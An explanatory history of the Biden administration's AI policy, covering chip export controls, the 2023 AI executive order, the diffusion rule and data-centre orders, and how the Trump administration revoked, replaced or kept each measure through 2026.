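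Subsidies could strengthen the American industry but did nothing to hold China back. In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. On October 7 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which ban certain sales abroad or require a license for them. The controls cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. They also covered foreign-made chips if the manufacturer had used American technology. Sullivan told The Wire China that the first Trump administration had pioneered this approach by blocking China from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

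Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on only a few technologies. He says his staff had considered retaliation beforehand and kept the controls narrow partly so that China would not cut off rare earths, metals that American industry buys mostly from Chinese processors. China did not cut them off while Biden was in office, but Sullivan admits that the administration moved too slowly to reduce dependence on China.

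The export controls also had gaps. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China modified chips with slower connections until Commerce changed the test a year later. Buchanan says he would have used the 2023 test from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, much sooner. For chipmaking machines, the administration negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead of imposing a blanket ban. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out to Buchanan that China's imports of these machines had doubled after the controls, and that one Chinese factory could be on the restricted list while another across the street was not.

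Some critics say the controls backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made this a national priority, and were spending heavily on it, long before 2022. He is right about the order of events, but the controls may still have helped China's chip industry by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers. Enforcement seems to be the harder problem, judging by Sullivan's own figures. In October 2026 he said that China made only about four percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raised its effective share to closer to 40 percent (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

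The national security memorandum that Biden signed on October 24, 2024 addressed whether the government would use AI at all. It told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, and made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. An accompanying framework banned certain uses, including taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War but Germany learned to use best. He says a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and a country that wastes that time gets "zero points". The administration had less than three months left to carry out the memorandum.

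Three weeks later, on November 16, Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Peru. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that the administration sought this because competition without regard for risk could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control. The statement was short and included no means of verification, and neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision. It mattered mainly as a precedent, since the two governments had agreed on very little else about AI.

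Sullivan, who now teaches at Harvard, returned to the subject of uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay he wrote with Tal Feldman. It asks whether AI progress will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and the right policy varies among them. If superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows. The controls become "essentially useless" if China has developed its own alternative to American chips, so the 2022 policy was a bet that catching up would be hard.

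Sullivan still thinks it was a good bet, and told The Verge in *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that selling China better chips was "just a gift". By October 2026 he put the American lead at about six months. He also said the most important race might be to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on the pace of development, but he expected the two countries to negotiate eventually.

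### How the policy combined their priorities

Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London in November 2023 that governments should not reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity, because an algorithm that wrongly cuts off an old man's health care is an existential threat to him. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo ran more of the work than any other department head, since her department handed out the chip subsidies, enforced the export controls and housed the AI Safety Institute. Zients mostly pushed for speed. Barack Obama met AI executives and congressional leaders on the administration's behalf, and Zients called his advice "critical", as Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

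These priorities could conflict. Economic officials worried that other countries would copy strict U.S. rules and stifle American companies. Civil rights groups worried that talk of future catastrophes would crowd out discrimination that was already happening. Reed refused to choose and said his job was "to lose sleep over both". The 2023 AI order gave each group something. Housing officials had to look at discriminatory tenant screening, the safety reports addressed catastrophic risk, and the rule on foreign cloud customers was aimed largely at China.

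Politico wrote that the order's 111 pages suggested an effort to "paper over" the tension between rival factions, in a passage quoted by Political Wire (2023). That is partly fair, because the order did not say which concern should take priority when two conflicted. But many of the tasks, such as investigating tenant screening and testing for bioweapons risk, competed only for staff and attention. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had feared that the White House would neglect bias, said she was "thrilled". Rob Atkinson, who had worked alongside Reed in the 1990s, objected to the whole effort, saying that the country was in a "tech panic cycle" and that the White House should have been a voice of caution.

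### Did a donor network write the order?

In late 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long advised the Pentagon, had helped shape the order's reporting rules. That year RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid for a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics believed that a wealthy network was steering the government's attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes, possibly to the benefit of leading companies such as Anthropic, with which the network had personal ties.

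RAND did not deny advising on the order, but defended this as the normal work of a policy institute and said that donors did not decide its conclusions. The critics' stronger evidence predates the RAND grants. Matheny founded a Georgetown research centre in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan worked there before they joined the White House. So the network's influence came through the people Biden hired as well as through outside advice.

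The network seems to have had a large influence on one important section of the order, but whether that influence was undue is a separate question. The reporting rules put a burden on the largest developers, Anthropic included, and on almost no one else. They also fell well short of the licences that some people worried about catastrophe wanted. Most of the order dealt with subjects the network cared less about, such as discrimination, workers and consumer fraud, and Reed, who led the drafting, came from outside it. The public could have judged the network's influence better if the White House had disclosed who advised on which parts.

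### Marc Andreessen's account

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, said in interviews after the 2024 election that senior officials had told him in meetings in Washington that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups. By his account, the government meant to let two or three large companies dominate AI under its close control, and could classify the underlying mathematics as it had once classified parts of nuclear physics. He said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

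Andreessen did not name the officials, so his account is hard to check, and the administration's public actions mostly suggest that it did not want to reserve AI for three companies. The reporting threshold exempted nearly every start-up. In January 2024 the government launched a pilot programme to give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, with help from more than 25 private and nonprofit partners. That July the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on.

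He may still have heard something like what he describes. The administration dealt mainly with a handful of large developers, and people in national security discuss centralised control of AI. In their essay, Sullivan and Feldman consider a new Manhattan Project for the most extreme of their eight worlds, which might put development in a single entity. But they weigh that against keeping several competing laboratories, and they see little security value in a national champion in a world where breakthroughs are easy to copy. An official who speculated about such ideas in 2024 could have alarmed an investor without describing a plan.

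## What became of his AI record after he left office?

### The count in October 2024

On October 30, 2024, a year after Biden signed his AI order, the White House announced that federal agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". Several of these actions affected people outside the government. AI developers had reported their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The AI Safety Institute had started testing major models before release. A pilot programme had given over 150 research teams in 34 states access to computing power and other AI resources. OSTP had finished its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and from 2025 federally funded researchers would have to buy from vendors that followed it.

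The total is a poor measure of what the order achieved, because an agency could finish a task by publishing a report or asking for public comments. It is also uncertain, as Courtney Radsch put it at 150 in a collection of assessments from Brookings (2024). The White House also listed at least one rule that was already under way when Biden signed the order. The health department had proposed in April 2023 that makers of certified medical-records software disclose how their predictive algorithms work. The White House reported hiring over 250 AI specialists. Ben Buchanan later estimated more than a thousand hires for 2023 and 2024, though he may have been counting more kinds of job.

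The Brookings contributors mostly approved of the order but disagreed about how much it had changed. Cameron Kerry thought its most important result was probably the guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run. One memo, M-24-10, required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. A second, M-24-18, covered buying AI. Kerry expected the rules to influence the market because the government is a large customer.

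Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's science office, agreed that the guidance was a key step but doubted that agencies would comply, since they could get waivers or read the rules narrowly. An order from Trump's first term already required agencies to list their uses of AI, but the Justice Department's 2023 list had only four entries. None was facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

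Radsch objected that the order did little about the market power of a few technology giants. Mark MacCarthy criticised the administration for avoiding the question of autonomous weapons in both the order and the October 2024 national security memorandum. Nicol Turner Lee wanted Congress to write the safeguards into law so they would not depend on who was president.

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they called "dangerous" and accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Donald Trump won the election on November 5. A month later, Alondra Nelson, the former head of OSTP, told NPR that one of Biden's legacies was to show that government could move much faster on technology than it had before (Shivaram, in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*). She was right about the speed, but Biden had achieved it with an executive order, which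 his successor could quickly cancel.

### Biden's last week

Near the end of a speech about his foreign policy at the State Department on January 13, 2025, Biden urged the next administration to carry forward two issues, AI and clean energy. "We are in the lead and we must stay in the lead," he said of AI (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken*, 2025). He said the country must not move AI offshore "as we once did with computer chips", and that the United States and its closest allies should protect people's rights, safety and data. Khalid (2025), in *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list*, found the choice of issues somewhat surprising, since wars and China had overshadowed both during his presidency. Her article quotes him as saying "as he once did", which sounds like an attack on Trump, but the official transcript has "we".

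The same day, the Commerce Department released a new export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The 2022 chip controls had been aimed mainly at China, but the diffusion rule covered the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying advanced AI chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed cut off. The roughly 120 countries in between each had a national cap on purchases.

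Commerce set the cap in units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A country in the middle group could import 790 million units in total from 2025 through 2027:

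790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

The cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years. Buyers did not need a licence for up to about 1,700 chips a year, and companies that met strict security standards could apply to go far above the cap. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had already published them. It defined these models using the 2023 AI order's threshold of 10^26 training operations.

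The caps were meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries, by smuggling or by renting computers there, and to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. Jake Sullivan's later estimate of how much China gained from smuggling and remote access suggests that the concern was real. But the rule offended countries that considered themselves friends, such as Poland and Switzerland, by placing them in the middle group. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, so the next administration would decide whether to enforce Biden's most ambitious export rule.

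On January 14 Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build very large AI data centres. The companies would pay the full cost and supply enough new clean power to match what they used, and Biden wanted the centres running by the end of 2027. The order was a response to the worry that AI would move offshore, as American companies were running short of electricity and building permits and other countries were offering both.

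He sounded much less friendly to the industry the next evening. In his farewell address, which Policy Magazine's *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025) prints in full, he said an "oligarchy" of extreme wealth was taking shape in America. He recalled Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex and said he was equally worried about "a tech-industrial complex". He complained that social media was "giving up on fact-checking", eight days after Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme.

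Biden called AI the most consequential technology "of our time, perhaps of all time". He said it might help end cancer, but without safeguards it could threaten people's rights, privacy and way of life, and change how they worked. He added that in the age of AI it was "more important than ever that the people must govern", and that America, not China, must lead AI development. These aims conflicted, because only a few very rich companies could afford data centres on the scale he had invited onto federal land the day before. His plan for beating China therefore depended on the concentrated power he was warning about.

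### What Trump revoked, replaced and kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order within hours of taking office, as one of 78 Biden actions listed in Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American AI "dominance". His administration made the other changes one at a time, through OMB memos, Commerce Department announcements and a July 2025 order on data centres, Executive Order 14318.

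| Biden's measure | What happened | Date and official document |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI order | Revoked | January 20, 2025: Executive Order 14148 |
| Rules on agencies' own use of AI | Replaced | April 3, 2025: OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Revoked, two days before companies had to comply | May 13, 2025: Commerce Department announcement |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 3, 2025: Commerce Department announcement |
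| Data centre order (January 2025) | Revoked, though the plan to use federal land continued | July 23, 2025: Executive Order 14318 |
| National security memorandum (October 2024) | Kept through 2025, under review | January 20, 2025: Executive Order 14148 ordered the review |
| Chip controls on China (October 2022) | Kept, but loosened | January 13, 2026: Commerce Department rule |
| Voluntary commitments (July 2023) | Kept, with no legal force | None: the promises belonged to the companies |

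The Trump White House gave two main reasons for dropping the 2023 AI order. It said that the order had put "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and that the administration wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The first reason is a weak description of what the order required of AI developers, which was mainly to submit reports. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. A better argument would have been that the reports were a first step towards licensing, which Biden had seemed to promise when he signed the order. The second reason reflected a disagreement over values. The order did tell agencies to look for discrimination by algorithms, which Biden's supporters saw as enforcing civil rights law and Trump's saw as politics.

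Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Buchanan answered Vance in his interview with Ezra Klein a few weeks later, saying that he and his colleagues had studied the early railways and discussed them with Biden. Crashes had frightened passengers away until air brakes, better signals and standard track made trains both safer and faster. The comparison fits the AI Safety Institute's testing better than it fits the reporting rules, which gave officials information but didn't make any model safer by themselves.

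Trump has not changed his mind since. In September 2026, when warnings about AI were widely reported, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", as quoted in Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

Despite the rhetoric, the new OMB memos kept much of the old structure. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, publish a list of their AI uses, and ensure testing and human oversight of the riskiest systems, which OMB now called "high-impact". But OMB dropped the requirement to check rights-related systems for unequal effects on different groups, one of the protections Friedler had praised. People also could no longer opt out of some automated decisions and have a human decide instead.

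The AI Safety Institute changed in a similar way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security for too long, but he gave the renamed centre much the same work as before. It was to be AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also study Chinese models and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome.

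Trump broke more sharply with Biden's policy on chips. The Commerce Department said the diffusion rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Trump preferred to bargain with one country at a time. Reuters reported the same week that the United Arab Emirates could get 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under a preliminary deal, ten times what the rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country in total over three years.

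The 2022 controls on China survived, but Trump treated them as negotiable. In April 2025 his administration tightened them by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. By July it had agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Lutnick had argued that selling China some American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, but Sullivan did not believe that China would stop building its own industry. Officials were still arguing about chip exports in November 2026, when the Associated Press reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blaming Lutnick's department for not restricting Nvidia's.

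Trump's White House objected to what it saw as climate and diversity conditions in Biden's order on data centres. Trump's version dropped the clean power requirement and included gas and coal plants among the projects to speed up. But his administration kept the idea of using federal land. The day after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

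The voluntary commitments were never binding, so nobody had to revoke them. In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had eventually signed on how well their public conduct matched their promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. Because the researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, a low score could mean that a company had broken its promises or that it had not disclosed what it did. Outsiders had no other way to check, which had been a weakness of the commitments from the start.

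### Why finished work can outlast a revoked order

Revoking an executive order cancels agencies' unfinished work under it but doesn't automatically undo what they have finished, so how much of Biden's order has lasted depends on what the agencies produced. In 2024, the Brookings collection called the order's future uncertain but noted that its principles might survive a repeal because federal agencies were doing much of the work.

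Final regulations are the hardest to remove, because they rest on laws passed by Congress. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. The health department's rule on predictive algorithms was still in force in December 2025, when the department proposed to drop the rule's main AI requirements.

Guidance is easier to withdraw, but someone still has to decide to withdraw it. Trump told OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace the DNA screening framework, so he accepted that there should be one. NIST's guidelines on generative AI remained useful to companies whether or not any order mentioned them. California used the 10^26 threshold in a 2025 law to decide which developers must publish safety plans, and New York adopted it in its own AI safety law that December.

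The continuing duties created under Biden were the most fragile part of his AI record. Commerce never finished its permanent reporting rule, so once Trump revoked Biden's AI order, developers no longer had to report their training plans and test results. The requirement, the order's strongest demand on private companies, had lasted less than a year. Many of the specialists hired under Biden were also vulnerable, because the federal layoffs of February 2025 fell heavily on recent hires.

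Members of Congress are now proposing some of what Biden could not order. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Biden's order required reports but gave no official the power to block a model. A law would also stay in force under a new president unless Congress repealed it. None of the three proposals has passed. Biden's order took effect the day he signed it, but each proposal would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

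### Biden since January 2025

Biden gave his first public speech as a former president in Chicago in April 2025. According to *Former President Joe Biden makes first speech since leaving White House* (Corstorphan, 2025), he defended Social Security and criticised the new administration without naming Trump. That summer he spoke at a conference of human resources managers in San Diego. SHRM, the professional association that hosted it, reported that he talked about family and leadership, described the president as "a chief people officer", and said he was working on a memoir.

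Biden's memoir, *Promise Me, America* (Biden, 2026), came out on November 17, 2026. It covers his campaign, his four years in office and his decisions to run again and then to withdraw. The press coverage is a poor guide to what he writes about AI. *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years* (Barrow, 2026) highlights the 2024 race, Israel, Afghanistan and the pandemic relief law, but not AI. The article is too short to show whether the 480-page book leaves AI out.

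Shoaib (2026) compared reviews of Biden's memoir in *Joe Biden's book called out over lack of accountability* and found that reviewers complained he admits few mistakes. Their complaints were mainly about Gaza and his decision to seek a second term, not technology. Biden also skipped the usual round of interviews, so reporters had little chance to ask him what he thought of the AI order's fate. His former counselor Steve Ricchetti answered the questions about the book in PBS News' *Biden releases memoir recounting his presidency and decision to drop out* (2026).
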